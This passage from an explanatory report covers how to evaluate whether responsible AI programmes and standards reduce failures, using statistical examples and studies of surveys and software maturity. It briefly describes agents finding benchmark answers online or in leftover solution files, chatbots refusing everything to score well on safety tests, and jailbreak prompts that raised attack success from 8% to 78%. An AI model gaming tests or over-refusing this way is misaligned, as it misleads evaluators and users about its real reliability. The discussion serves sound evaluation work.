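| Both together | 80 (4%) | 50 (2.5%) |

Shop B appears better in the combined figures, but shop A's chatbot made fewer mistakes on the only questions both chatbots answered. Shop A's own questions may be harder. Its board should still worry about the 6%, because those questions are closest to what its customers ask.

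The core can only cover what the systems have in common. Two shops' chatbots do much of the same work, but there is almost no overlap between a chatbot and a CV-screening tool. Each type of use, such as customer service or recruitment, therefore needs its own core, and somebody has to maintain it.

### When the score becomes the target

When buyers choose products by their test scores, suppliers have a reason to raise those scores in whatever way is easiest. NIST's warning about Goodhart's law applies especially to shared tests, because one set of questions affects many sales.

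Test questions may leak into a model's training data. Before its programme, the shop's chatbot got 50 of 10,000 prepared questions wrong. Suppose the supplier then trains a new model on web pages that contain 40% of those questions with their answers, and the model gets all of that 40% right. It should then get about 30 wrong in total, which is the improvement the manager reported to the board, but customers with other questions would notice no difference. Agents can also find answers during the test. The International Network's list of known problems includes agents searching online for benchmark answers and finding solution files left in the test environment. It recommends switching off internet access where the task does not require it.

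A supplier may also tune a system to the test without seeing the questions. AILuminate counts only violating answers, so a chatbot that refused every request could have a violation rate close to 0%. Ghosh and colleagues therefore forbid developers from making a system selectively refuse to discuss the hazard topics. MLCommons also requires the advertised system to have the same instructions, weights and safety features as the tested one, and may permanently ban a developer who breaks the rules.

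Outsiders can't easily prove that a developer has tuned its system to a test, but two measurements show how much a safety score can depend on the form of the prompts. On MLCommons' jailbreak test, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade when the prompts included tricks for getting round safeguards, and six dropped by two grades. In a study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used software that adapts prompts to the system it is attacking, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A supplier could therefore do well on familiar prompts while remaining vulnerable to others, though neither result shows that a developer had tuned its system.

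A supplier can use selective reporting to make its results look better even without access to the questions. Suppose a chatbot fails 5% of the time, and its supplier tests it ten times with a different random sample of 200 questions each time. The best of the ten results will average about 2.8%. Publishing only that result would almost halve the chatbot's apparent failure rate, even though the test was real.

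Leaving out part of a test can have a similar effect, even without any intent to mislead. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70%, but if it failed the other 23, its score on the full test would be 66.8%.

Reuel and colleagues found that most results are reported by only one party, so outsiders can seldom detect such choices. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that outside auditors take over the measuring. A less drastic rule would require suppliers to register each official test before running it and to publish every result, including those from abandoned tests.

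#### How far withheld tests help

Secret prompts make memorisation much harder and can also reveal it. Because MLCommons drew its practice and official prompts from the same pool, a system should do about equally well on both. If 2% of its answers violate the rules on the practice prompts and 5% on the official ones, the developer has probably fitted the system to the practice prompts. MLCommons keeps other prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official test to look for the same gap.

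Test questions are harder to keep secret when the supplier runs the model on its own computers, because the tester must send the questions there. Ghosh and colleagues list this as one way a benchmark can fail. AITE reduces the risk by having developers submit models to a closed environment at NIST. Under either arrangement, a developer can still test many versions privately and submit the best one.

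Withholding test questions also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Researchers found the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench because they could read them. A body that keeps its questions secret could let independent reviewers inspect them in confidence, or publish each set after retiring it.

Replacing a test's questions protects it from leaks but makes it harder to compare results from before and after a programme, which an evaluation of the programme depends on. Under MLCommons' rules, publishers must label results from outdated versions of AILuminate as obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers were violating on the old version before its supplier began a safety programme, and 8% are on a new version two years later. The rate may have fallen because the new prompts are easier. To find out, the supplier would have to run the old chatbot on the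 new version of the test, which it can do only if it kept a working copy.

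## Whether fewer failures can be credited to the programme

Even a fair comparison does not show why a failure rate changed. Suppose the shop has solved its problems with counting and testing, and its chatbot's failure rate did fall from 5 wrong answers per thousand conversations in the year before the programme to 3 in the year after. To credit the programme, the manager needs to know the *counterfactual*, which here is the failure rate the chatbot would have had in the second year without the programme. Nobody can observe that rate, because the shop had a programme that year, so the manager has to estimate it. A before-and-after comparison assumes that the rate would have stayed at 5.

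### Other reasons for a fall

Failures may fall because the supplier shipped a better model. In the earlier example, the new model alone would have cut the rate from 5 to 3.5, so the programme accounted for only a quarter of the fall to 3. Other changes could produce the whole fall without the programme.

The overall failure rate can fall even if the programme has no effect, because customers may shift to easier questions, as described earlier. For example, a chatbot might get 9 in a thousand refund conversations wrong and 1 in a thousand conversations about parcel tracking. If refunds go from half of all conversations to a quarter, and the rest are about parcel tracking, the overall rate drops from 5 in a thousand to 3. The manager can detect this by comparing the failure rate over time for each kind of conversation separately.

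The failure rate might also have fallen because the shop withdrew a weak product. For example, its website chatbot might have held 180,000 conversations in the first year and failed in 3 per thousand, while a telephone assistant held 20,000 and failed in 23 per thousand, giving a combined rate of 5 per thousand. If the shop then dropped the telephone assistant, the rate would fall to 3 with no change to the chatbot. The programme deserves credit if the shop dropped the assistant because a review under the programme found the failures, but not if it did so because few customers used it. The failure counts are the same in both cases, so the manager also needs a record of why the shop made the decision.

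Comparing companies with and without a programme raises a different problem, because careful companies may be more likely to start one. A careful company might have had 3 failures per thousand the year before its programme and 3 the year after, while a careless rival without a programme had 5 in both years. A comparison of the second year alone would show 40% fewer failures at the company with the programme, even though the programme had not reduced them. BCG's figure of nearly 30% fewer failures comes from a comparison of this kind.

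A company may also start a programme because it has just had an unusually bad year, in which case the next year would probably have been better anyway.

These errors can also hide a success. If the shop let its chatbot handle more complicated refunds in the second year, the failure rate might have risen to 8 without the programme. A rate that stayed at 5 would then be a good result, but a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

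### Lane's method for evaluating standards

In her January 2026 report for NIST, Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, sets out how evaluators of AI standards could deal with such problems. Her subject is the effect of developing a standard, so her counterfactual is a world without that standard or with a different one. For a responsible AI programme, the counterfactual is the same organisation without the programme. The two effects can differ. If shops with a programme cut their failure rate from 5 to 4 whether they used private tests or a shared standard, the programmes may have worked, but the standard did not prevent any additional failures, though it could still have made the results easier to compare.

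#### From inputs to goals

Lane asks evaluators to begin with a *theory of change*, an account of how an intervention should lead to its goals. She divides it into five links. The right-hand column shows them adapted to the shop's programme.

| Link | For an AI standard | For the shop's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, existing research, earlier standards | Staff time, a budget, a set of test questions |
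| Activities | A committee's work on the text | Reviews, tests and weekly checks of complaints |
| Outputs | The published standard | Test reports and lists of faults to correct |
| Outcomes | Organisations adopt the standard | Teams correct the faults before release |
| Goals | More innovation, lower costs, trustworthy AI systems | Fewer wrong answers and smaller losses for customers |

The links help an evaluator find where a programme breaks down. If reviewers reported 40 faults and the software team corrected only 5, an unchanged failure rate would not show that reviews are useless. Benjamins warns that an organisation may detect a failure and not act on it, which would be a breakdown between outputs and outcomes.

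Lane treats adoption as the main outcome for standards, since a standard that nobody uses cannot have much effect. Adoption is hard to measure. She suggests looking at purchases and downloads, citations, surveys of possible users, and whether organisations' published material is consistent with the standard. An evaluator of the shop's programme has an easier task and could check how many of the year's releases went through the required review.

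Lane recommends collecting data on every link before the intervention starts. She also says that the evaluators should be independent outsiders with experience of such evaluations, and that they should first study whether an evaluation is feasible. It may not be if there are too few cases or too many other changes at the same time.

#### Building a comparison

An evaluator can estimate the counterfactual in several ways. Lane lists six, which a company with many shops or products could adapt as follows:

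- *Before and after.* Use each shop's earlier failure rate as the estimate, with all the problems described above.
- *Matching.* Compare each shop that has the programme with one that doesn't but has a similar size, range of goods and past failure rate.
- *Propensity score matching.* Estimate how likely each shop was to start a programme, given such characteristics, and give more weight to comparison shops that were about as likely to start one.
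- *Regression discontinuity.* If the company requires the programme only for chatbots with more than 10,000 conversations a month, compare chatbots just above the limit with those just below it.
- *Difference in differences.* Compare the change in shops with the programme with the change in shops without it.
- *Synthetic control.* Combine several shops without the programme into a weighted average whose failure rate used to move like that of the shop under study.

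Matching can adjust only for differences the company has recorded. The shops that volunteered may also have had more conscientious managers than their matches, a difference that no record shows. The regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem, because a chatbot with 10,100 conversations a month is probably much like one with 9,900, unless managers held the numbers down to escape the programme. But the result applies only to chatbots near the limit.

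Lane also says that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while evaluations that use existing data can be quite cheap. A company that logs its chatbots' conversations already has much of the data it needs.

#### Four threats

Lane describes four ways in which an evaluation of a standard can go wrong, and each has a counterpart for programmes.

One issue is *internal validity*, or whether the intervention caused the change. AI products often draw on several standards at once, so evaluators may struggle to isolate the effect of one. A shop that started its programme in the same month it changed supplier has the same difficulty. Another issue is *construct validity*, or whether a measure captures what it is meant to, which matters as much for outcome measures as for tests.

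The third threat is self-selection. Most AI standards are voluntary, so the organisations that help to write them may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the outcome. Lane therefore often prefers to compare changes between groups rather than levels. The fourth threat concerns external validity, since a standard that worked in one setting may not work in another. For example, a programme that reduced a shop's wrong answers about refunds might do little for a bank's lending software.

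#### How little anyone has measured

According to Lane, very little previous work evaluates whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and what exists is largely descriptive. She calls the literature even scarcer or non-existent for new technologies such as AI. Her reasons include poor data and the fact that people often treat publishing a standard as an end in itself.

Nobody has yet applied her method to standards, although it is well established in fields such as medicine and development aid. Evaluators may also have to wait for results. She notes that investments in agricultural research most commonly took 11 to 20 years to produce a return, although she thinks AI's faster pace may shorten the wait. A company can evaluate its own programme more quickly, because failures occur every week and the company controls who gets the programme first.

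### A difference in differences

In this example, a retail group runs an online shop in each of 20 countries, and all the shops use the same supplier's chatbot. Ten shops start a responsible AI programme and ten do not. The group counts only wrong answers that cost a customer more than $100, and it uses the same method to find them in every shop.

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Year before | Year after | Change |
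|---|---|---|---|
| Shops with the programme | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Shops without the programme | 7 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1.5 |

The shops without the programme also improved, perhaps because the supplier shipped a better model. If the others would have improved by the same amount, their rate would have fallen from 8 to 6.5 without the programme. It fell to 5, so the group can credit the programme with 1.5 of the fall of 3:

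effect = (5 − 8) − (5.5 − 7) = −1.5

If the ten shops with the programme held 10 million conversations in the second year, they had 500 failures instead of the expected 650, so the programme prevented 150. A before-and-after comparison would have given 300. Comparing the two groups only in the second year would have given 50, a difference of 0.5 per 100,000 conversations.

The calculation depends on the *parallel trends* assumption that both groups would have changed alike without the programme. Nobody can test this directly, but data from earlier years can help to assess it. The assumption would be more plausible if both groups' rates had fallen by about 1 in each of the previous three years. It would be less plausible if the ten shops had volunteered after an unusually bad year, because their rate might then have fallen by 2.5 anyway, and the programme would account for only 0.5 of the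 fall.

"Alike" can mean improving by the same amount or by the same percentage. The comparison shops' rate fell by 1.5, which is 21% of 7. If the other shops' rate would have fallen by the same percentage without the programme, it would have gone from 8 to 6.3, and the programme's effect would be 1.3. The group should choose between the two versions before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick the more flattering one.

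Shops without the programme may copy parts of it. If a manager in Spain borrows the French shop's test questions and corrects several faults, the programme has helped both shops. Comparing the two underestimates the programme's effect, because it assumes Spain would have improved anyway. Better detection of failures at the shops with the programme would also make the effect look smaller, so both groups need the same random audits.

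### When the numbers are too small

A company may do all this correctly and still have too few incidents to tell whether its programme reduced them. If it records 10 serious incidents in the year before the programme and 5 in the year after, with equal use in both years, chance could easily have produced the fall.

If the underlying rate did not change, each of the 15 incidents was equally likely to occur in either year, like 15 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 and 5, in either direction, is about 30%. Statisticians call this a two-sided *p-value* of 0.30, and by convention they usually treat chance as an unlikely explanation only when the value is below 0.05. The same calculation for a fall from 40 incidents to 20 gives about 0.01.

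| Incidents before | Incidents after | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.01 |

Even a fall from five incidents to none does not quite reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A fall from 10 incidents to 5 is compatible with anything from an 87% fall in the underlying rate to a 60% rise, so it gives very little evidence of whether the programme worked. A fall from 40 to 20 is compatible with a fall in the underlying rate of between 12% and 72%.

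The result also depends on how much the company used its AI systems. If they handled twice as many cases in the second year, the company would have expected twice as many incidents, so a fall from 10 to 5 would be much more surprising, with a p-value of about 0.01.

All these figures are valid only if incidents occur independently, but one fault often causes several incidents. If each fault led to four incidents, a fall from 40 incidents to 20 would be a fall from 10 faults to 5, and the p-value would return to 0.30. Companies should therefore record which incidents have the same cause.

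A difference in differences needs even more data, because it combines the chance variation in four counts. In the retail example, 10 million conversations per group per year would give an estimated effect of 1.5, with a margin of error of about 1.0 either way. With 1 million, the margin would be about 3.1, so the programme might have done a great deal of good or some harm. These margins allow only for chance in the counts. If the shops' trends also vary for local reasons, that will add uncertainty that more conversations from the same shops will not remove.

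A company with few serious incidents can also count minor failures and near misses, combine results from several teams, or run the evaluation for longer. Counting minor failures is quickest, but the company then has to assume that the programme affects minor and serious failures alike. A check that catches misquoted return periods may do nothing to stop the chatbot from revealing a customer's card details.

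### Staggered starts and random assignment

A company that plans to give every team the programme can still create a comparison group by starting the teams at different times. Ideally, it would choose the order at random, so that the most careful teams don't all go first. Large companies rarely have enough trainers and reviewers to start everywhere at once, so a staggered start may cost little extra.

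The table shows invented failure rates per 100,000 uses for three groups of teams. The programme lowers a group's rate by 1.5 as soon as it starts, and a better model from the supplier lowers every group's rate by 1.5 in the third quarter.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, starts in quarter 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Group B, starts in quarter 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
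| Group C, starts in quarter 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |

Group B's rate fell by 3 in the quarter its programme started. Group C's rate fell by 1.5 in the same quarter without the programme, so the programme's effect on group B was 1.5, the same as for group A. The fourth quarter is less useful because by then every group has the programme. The company could compare group C with the two earlier groups, but if their programmes were still becoming more effective, this would understate the programme's effect on group C.

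The number of teams matters as well as the number of uses. If each group had only one team, a new manager in team A could have caused the whole improvement in the second quarter. With ten teams in each group and a random order, such coincidences tend to cancel out.

Random assignment can also test a single measure. The shop could have a second program check every refund amount in a random half of conversations, then audit both halves for wrong answers. Customers in both halves would use the same chatbot in the same weeks, so a better model or a change in customers' questions would affect both equally. To test other measures, the company could randomly choose which releases get an additional review, or which engineers get training first. It would be wrong to withhold a measure at random if the company already had good evidence that it prevents serious injuries.

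*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2020) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned about 400 AI engineers to working conditions that varied their incentives, training data, awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics, and the researchers compared 8.2 million predictions with the actual performance of 20,000 people.

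Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. But better data also made engineers work harder and respond more to incentives, which accounted for a third of its benefit. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. A company that has relied on hiring such engineers to reduce bias therefore has reason to look at its data first.

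Random assignment lets Cowgill and Dell'Acqua attribute these differences to the conditions with some confidence. But they measured bias in predictions, not failures among a company's customers. A company also cannot add up the effects of separate measures to get the effect of a whole programme, because they may catch the same faults. If a review catches 40% of faults and a test catches 50%, the two together catch 70% if they work independently, but only 50% if the test catches everything the review does. To measure the combined effect, the company could randomly assign each release to get the review, the test, both or neither.

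### Firms that credit their own policies

Much of the published evidence on programmes comes instead from surveys, including the previously mentioned one by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents rose from 17% in the 2024 survey to 25% in the next one. But among organisations that had incidents, the share reporting three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%. These percentages describe different groups, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

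| | 2024 survey | Next survey | Whom the percentage covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies reduced incidents | 17% | 25% | All who answered, with or without policies |
| Policies reduced incidents | 22% | About 28% | Only organisations with policies |
| Had any incident | 8% | 8% | All organisations |
| Had three to five incidents | 30% | 50% | Only organisations that had an incident |
| Had three to five incidents | 2.4% | 4% | All organisations |

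The 22% comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which excluded organisations without policies. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* gives the same figure for companies that had already invested in responsible AI. The newer edition's percentages include organisations without policies, whose share fell from 24% to 11%. Without them, the newer figure is 28%. The rise among organisations with policies is therefore about 6 percentage points, rather than the 8 that Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, repeated from the report. The rest of the reported increase came from more organisations having policies to credit.

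The rise from 30% to 50% involves very few organisations. The 2024 survey had 759 respondents. The next, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, had about 500, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). In each survey, 8% of respondents reported incidents, which is about 61 organisations in the first and 40 in the second. The 30% and 50% are shares of those groups, or roughly 18 and 20 organisations, so chance could account for much of the rise.

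It also does not show that affected organisations had more incidents in total. The share with one or two incidents fell from 42% to 29%, but the share with ten or more also fell, from 11% to 8%. Taking the midpoint of each range and counting "ten or more" as 12 gives an average of 4.3 incidents per affected organisation in the first survey and 4.4 in the second. Stanford HAI describes the results as an increase in incidents, but McKinsey's description of their frequency as stable fits the figures better.

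The organisations' belief that their policies reduced incidents is harder to explain. An organisation's incident count can fall only if it had incidents before. In the 2024 survey, 8% reported an incident in the past year and another 3% did not know, yet a quarter of respondents in the next survey credited their policies with a decrease. Those respondents may have compared the present with several years earlier, used a looser definition of incident than the OECD's, which the survey used for its counts, or given an impression without counting. Many respondents were also judging their own work, since the survey went to people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment.

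The survey recorded whether people who work on responsible AI believe their policies prevented incidents, and this belief became somewhat more common. These answers cannot establish how many incidents the policies prevented, because each respondent had to imagine what would have happened without them.

McKinsey also reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to get material financial benefits from AI, and presents this as a reason to invest. Company size might explain part of the relationship, because very large companies are much more likely to spend that much. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of companies with revenue of $30 billion or more expected to do so, while most companies with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million.

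### Infosys's 39%

*Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (Infosys Knowledge Institute, 2025) makes the more specific claim that "leaders", the companies that met all the institute's standards, had 39% lower losses from AI incidents. In March and April 2025, the institute surveyed about 1,500 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion and scored their companies against its own list of good practices. The institute belongs to Infosys, an IT company that sells responsible AI services.

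| | Leaders | Followers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies | 2% | 15% | 83% |
| Incident cost per AI initiative | $10,700 | $17,600 | $17,600 |
| Average severity of incidents, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The survey included only 25 leaders, so a few unusual companies could change the result, especially since 8% of all respondents reported losses of more than $2 million over two years. If the institute averaged each company's cost per initiative, one additional leader with 10 initiatives and a loss of $2 million would raise the leaders' average to about $18,000, slightly above everyone else's.

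It is also odd that followers and beginners had identical costs, when followers met about three-quarters of the standards and beginners only a few. Most of the improvement in severity, by contrast, was between those two groups. Programmes might reduce costs only once they are complete, but with only 25 leaders, chance is at least as good an explanation.

The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in total or per initiative. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys Knowledge Institute argues that team size did not directly cause this, because larger teams oversee more initiatives and detect more incidents. This is reasonable, since these companies averaged 115 initiatives, compared with 93 at companies with medium-sized teams and 75 at those with the smallest, so their losses per initiative were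 probably lower. The 39% calls for the same caution, because leaders may also differ from other companies in the kinds of AI they use or in how they count an initiative.

Cause and effect may run the other way, since the institute suggests that companies improve their programmes by learning from incidents. It questioned each company only once, so it cannot establish whether the incidents or the improvements came first. In its appendix, the institute describes its findings as correlations with several possible explanations, but in its summary it writes that leaders "can expect" the lower losses.

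The losses are executives' estimates and exclude fines and damage to reputation. Infosys's survey also defined incidents very broadly, including a lack of explainability, which need not have harmed anyone. Ninety-five percent of its respondents reported at least one incident in the past two years, compared with 8% in a single year in McKinsey's survey.

The survey shows only that 25 companies with extensive programmes reported lower costs per initiative than the rest. To test whether the programmes caused the difference, the institute could survey the same companies again in two years and see whether losses fell more at those that had since improved their programmes.

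### A study of 480 failures

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used public reports of 480 incidents from the AIID instead of executives' answers. They started with 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of AI systems in use, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then used automated keyword searches to look for signs of nine measures that the EU AI Act, NIST's framework or EU data protection law calls for.

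In their conclusion, Mumtaz and colleagues write that more than 93% of the incidents lacked basic elements of governance. The figures they give for the four elements they name are slightly lower:

- continuous monitoring: absent in 90.6% of incidents
- communication protocols: absent in 90.6%
- accountability structures: absent in 91.5%
- plans for responding to incidents: absent in 92.7%.

"Absent" here means the searches found no sign of the element in the incident's records. A company may have had a detailed response plan that no journalist mentioned. The researchers acknowledge that missing public evidence may reflect a real failure or a limit of the reporting.

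The larger problem is that the study includes only failures. To learn whether response plans prevent incidents, we would also need to know how common the plans are among AI systems that did not fail. The table assumes that the 480 incidents occurred at 480 different systems out of 10,000 and that the 92.7% figure is correct, which gives 445 incidents at systems without a plan and 35 at systems with one.

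| Share of all systems without a plan | Incident rate without a plan | Incident rate with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9% | 0.7% |
| 92.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 97% | 4.6% | 11.7% |

The same 480 incidents are therefore compatible with plans being very effective, making no difference, or being associated with more incidents. Even the first row would not prove that the plans prevented incidents, since careful companies may be more likely to write them.

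Mumtaz and colleagues judged that companies at least partly met the AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after release in 87.5% of the 24 incidents they detected through their own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of the 456 incidents that outsiders discovered. Part of this difference follows from the scoring, because how an incident came to light was one of the two things the researchers used to judge whether a company met the requirement. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

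The researchers caution that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and that incidents companies detect and resolve quietly may never reach the AIID. They present the 24 cases as a reason to try internal monitoring first, not as an estimate of its effect. Because they measured compliance after a failure had occurred, a high score does not mean that monitoring prevented other failures.

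The study shows how rarely public records of AI failures contain evidence of the measures that regulators and standards bodies recommend. Researchers could learn more by adding a comparison group, as medical researchers do in a *case-control study*. For each system that failed, they would find two or three of similar type and size that had been in use for as long without a recorded incident, and ask every operator for the same documents. If 93% of the operators whose systems failed had no response plan, compared with 60% of the others, the plans would look promising enough to test in a staggered start.

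## Whether mature processes and certificates have reduced failures in other fields

Researchers have studied whether formal processes and certificates reduce software defects, workplace injuries and cyber insurance claims, often with better data than anyone has for AI. Organisations with better processes often had fewer or less serious failures, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Only the studies of safety inspections could use random selection.

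### What a level or certificate confirms

A *maturity level* rates how complete and established an organisation's practices are. The best-known scale in software is the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) describes its five levels. The right-hand column applies them to a team that tests a shop's chatbot.

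| Level | How the organisation works | How the team might test the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has no settled process and relies on capable individuals | Someone tests it when there is time |
| 2 | Managers plan and track each project | Every release has a test plan |
| 3 | All projects share processes, training and measures | Every team uses the same test procedure |
| 4 | Managers use statistics to control the process | Staff investigate when a test finds unusually few errors |
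| 5 | Managers also use statistics to improve the process | Staff trace recurring errors to a cause and change how they work |

Assessors award a level after checking which practices an organisation follows. An organisation could rise from level 1 to level 3 while its chatbot gave as many wrong answers as before, for example because every team now tested it with the same poor set of questions. At level 4 the organisation has to measure errors, but the maturity model sets no maximum failure rate for all organisations.

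A certificate usually shows whether a standard's requirements were met, rather than giving a maturity level. Neither measures failures, so researchers have to get failure counts from another source and check whether they are related to the levels or certificates.

### Twenty years at one software firm

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) is one of the most detailed studies of this kind. It examines an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code that a large technology company built for one customer over 20 years. During that time, the company's processes rose from level 1 to level 5, according to assessors from outside the division that did the work.

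The researchers analysed 7,545 defects. The company and its customer found 6,190 of them in tests before the customer accepted the software, and users reported the other 1,355 later. Each defect is a flaw in the software that could cause many failures or none.

Every defect had one of four severity ratings: a crash, the failure of a function, a minor error or a cosmetic one. The researchers treated the first two as severe. The company and the customer followed a written procedure and reviewed each other's ratings. These checks matter because the contract required the company to fix severe defects quickly once the software was in use, which gave the company a reason to rate defects as minor and the customer a reason to rate them as severe.

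Harter and colleagues then estimated how likely a defect was to be severe at each maturity level. They adjusted for each project's size and complexity and for how vague its requirements were. For defects found in use, they also adjusted for the share of severe defects in earlier tests. Team size, experience and staff turnover made no statistically significant difference.

| Estimated share of defects that were severe | Level 1 | Level 5 |
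|---|---|---|
| Found before acceptance, average project | 64% | 53% |
| Found in use, average project | 80% | 26% |
| Found in use, simpler project | 77% | 37% |
| Found in use, more complex project | 83% | 17% |

The result for defects found in use is much stronger than the one for defects found before acceptance. Before adjustment, the maturity level and the severity of defects found before acceptance were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). Adjusting for complexity is reasonable, because projects at higher levels tended to be more complex, which could have hidden a benefit. But the adjusted result has a p-value of 0.03 in a one-sided test, or about 0.06 in a two-sided one.

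The study also measures the share of defects that were severe, not their number. Suppose users report 100 defects at level 1, 80 of them severe. If they report 100 at level 5 and 26 are severe, the software has improved a great deal. But the share would also fall to 26% if users still reported 80 severe defects and the number of minor ones rose from 20 to 228, perhaps because staff had encouraged them to report everything.

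That extreme case is unlikely. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) studied 30 products from a similar company, possibly the same one, and found that defect rates fell significantly as processes improved, though by less with each further improvement. Serious defects can still fall by less than defects overall. Harter and colleagues cite a programme at Hewlett-Packard that cut defects per line of code to a sixth of their original level in nine years but cut critical and serious ones only to two-fifths, so the remaining defects were more serious on average.

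The effect of maturity is also hard to separate from the effect of time. The company took 12 years to get from level 1 to level 3, and better tools or growing knowledge of the system could have reduced severe defects over the same period. It briefly fell back to level 2 in the thirteenth year, but one short reversal does little to separate the two effects. The 7,545 defects also came from only about 70 products at one company, so they are not fully independent evidence.

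### Motorola and the programming course

Motorola reported an even larger improvement, this time in the number of defects. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared about 34 projects in the company's government electronics division. It measured project size in *assembly-equivalent lines*, which adjust for differences in how much a single line of code does in different programming languages.

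| Level | Projects | Defects per million assembly-equivalent lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 890 |
| 3 | 5 | 411 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 |

The rate at level 5 was about a seventh of the rate at level 2. But Diaz and Sligo warn that higher maturity levels were not the only cause, because the division also ran separate major initiatives to improve quality and shorten development.

The definition of a defect also affects the comparison. Motorola counted a problem as a defect only if it escaped the stage in which someone introduced it. A design mistake that a colleague caught in a design review was an "error" and did not count, but one that testers found later was a defect. More reviews could therefore lower the defect rate even if programmers made as many mistakes as before. Catching mistakes early saves money, but these figures do not measure how often the finished software failed.

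The projects also rated their own maturity, and most were still unfinished. Diaz and Sligo allowed for the unfinished work by counting only the share of the code that was complete. But the level 5 projects may have been newer, since the division was trying to start all new projects at that level. If so, the adjustment may not be enough, because testers find many defects late in a project.

Four sets of published figures in Paulk's review of earlier work all show fewer defects at level 5 than at level 1, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Organisations at level 5 had between 1/15 and 1/61 as many defects as those at level 1, so a manager who used these figures to predict the benefit of a programme could be wrong by a factor of four.

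Paulk strongly supports disciplined work but is more cautious about maturity levels in his own results. He mainly used data from a course in which programmers wrote up to ten programs and gradually adopted practices such as planning and reviewing their own code. The quality of their programs improved by a factor of about five. The best quarter of programmers improved by a factor of at least two and the weakest quarter by at least four. Some of the improvement may have come from the practice they gained during the course.

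Paulk found that detailed measures, such as how long someone spent on a review, explained quality better than broad categories such as a maturity level. Large differences between individuals also remained after everyone had adopted the same practices. An evaluator who wants to know why one team's AI system fails less should therefore record what each team does, as well as its overall rating. Paulk regards his limited industry data as indicative, not definitive.

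### ISO 9001 and adoption in name only

ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality in any kind of business. Organisations can obtain a certificate for it, as they can for its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

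Injuries are only an indirect test, since the standard covers quality, not workplace safety. The matching also cannot rule out other differences between the companies. In the data Levine and Toffel used for matching, only about 0.6% of companies adopted the standard in a given year. Some may have done so because they were about to win a large customer that required a certificate. The new customer could then explain their growth and survival, even if the standard changed little about how they worked.

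An organisation that wants a certificate mainly to satisfy customers may write the documents and pass the audit while its staff carry on as before. If a standard's practices halved failures wherever staff followed them, but staff at 40% of certified companies did not, failures at certified companies would fall by 30% on average. An evaluator who knew only that average could not tell whether the standard was weak or many companies had ignored it.

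Paulk found a less deliberate version of this problem. Programmers carried out the required reviews but often read the code faster than recommended. He also examined code inspections, in which colleagues look for defects together, at one highly mature organisation. Some exceeded the recommended limit of 250 lines an hour. An auditor who checked only whether inspections took place would have missed this.

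The faster inspections found 72% of the defects and the slower ones 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. So this organisation's data do not show that breaking the rule did harm. An evaluator should check both whether staff follow a practice and whether the practice works.

Evidence from computer security is similar. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department, DSIT, surveyed 53 organisations with a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but none for the UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the scheme's basic technical requirements. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an organisation with a management certificate has every basic protection in place. The finding does not prove that these organisations had adopted ISO 27001 in name only,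 because they may have chosen other protections.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials requires five types of technical protection: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, defences against malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment that a certification body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

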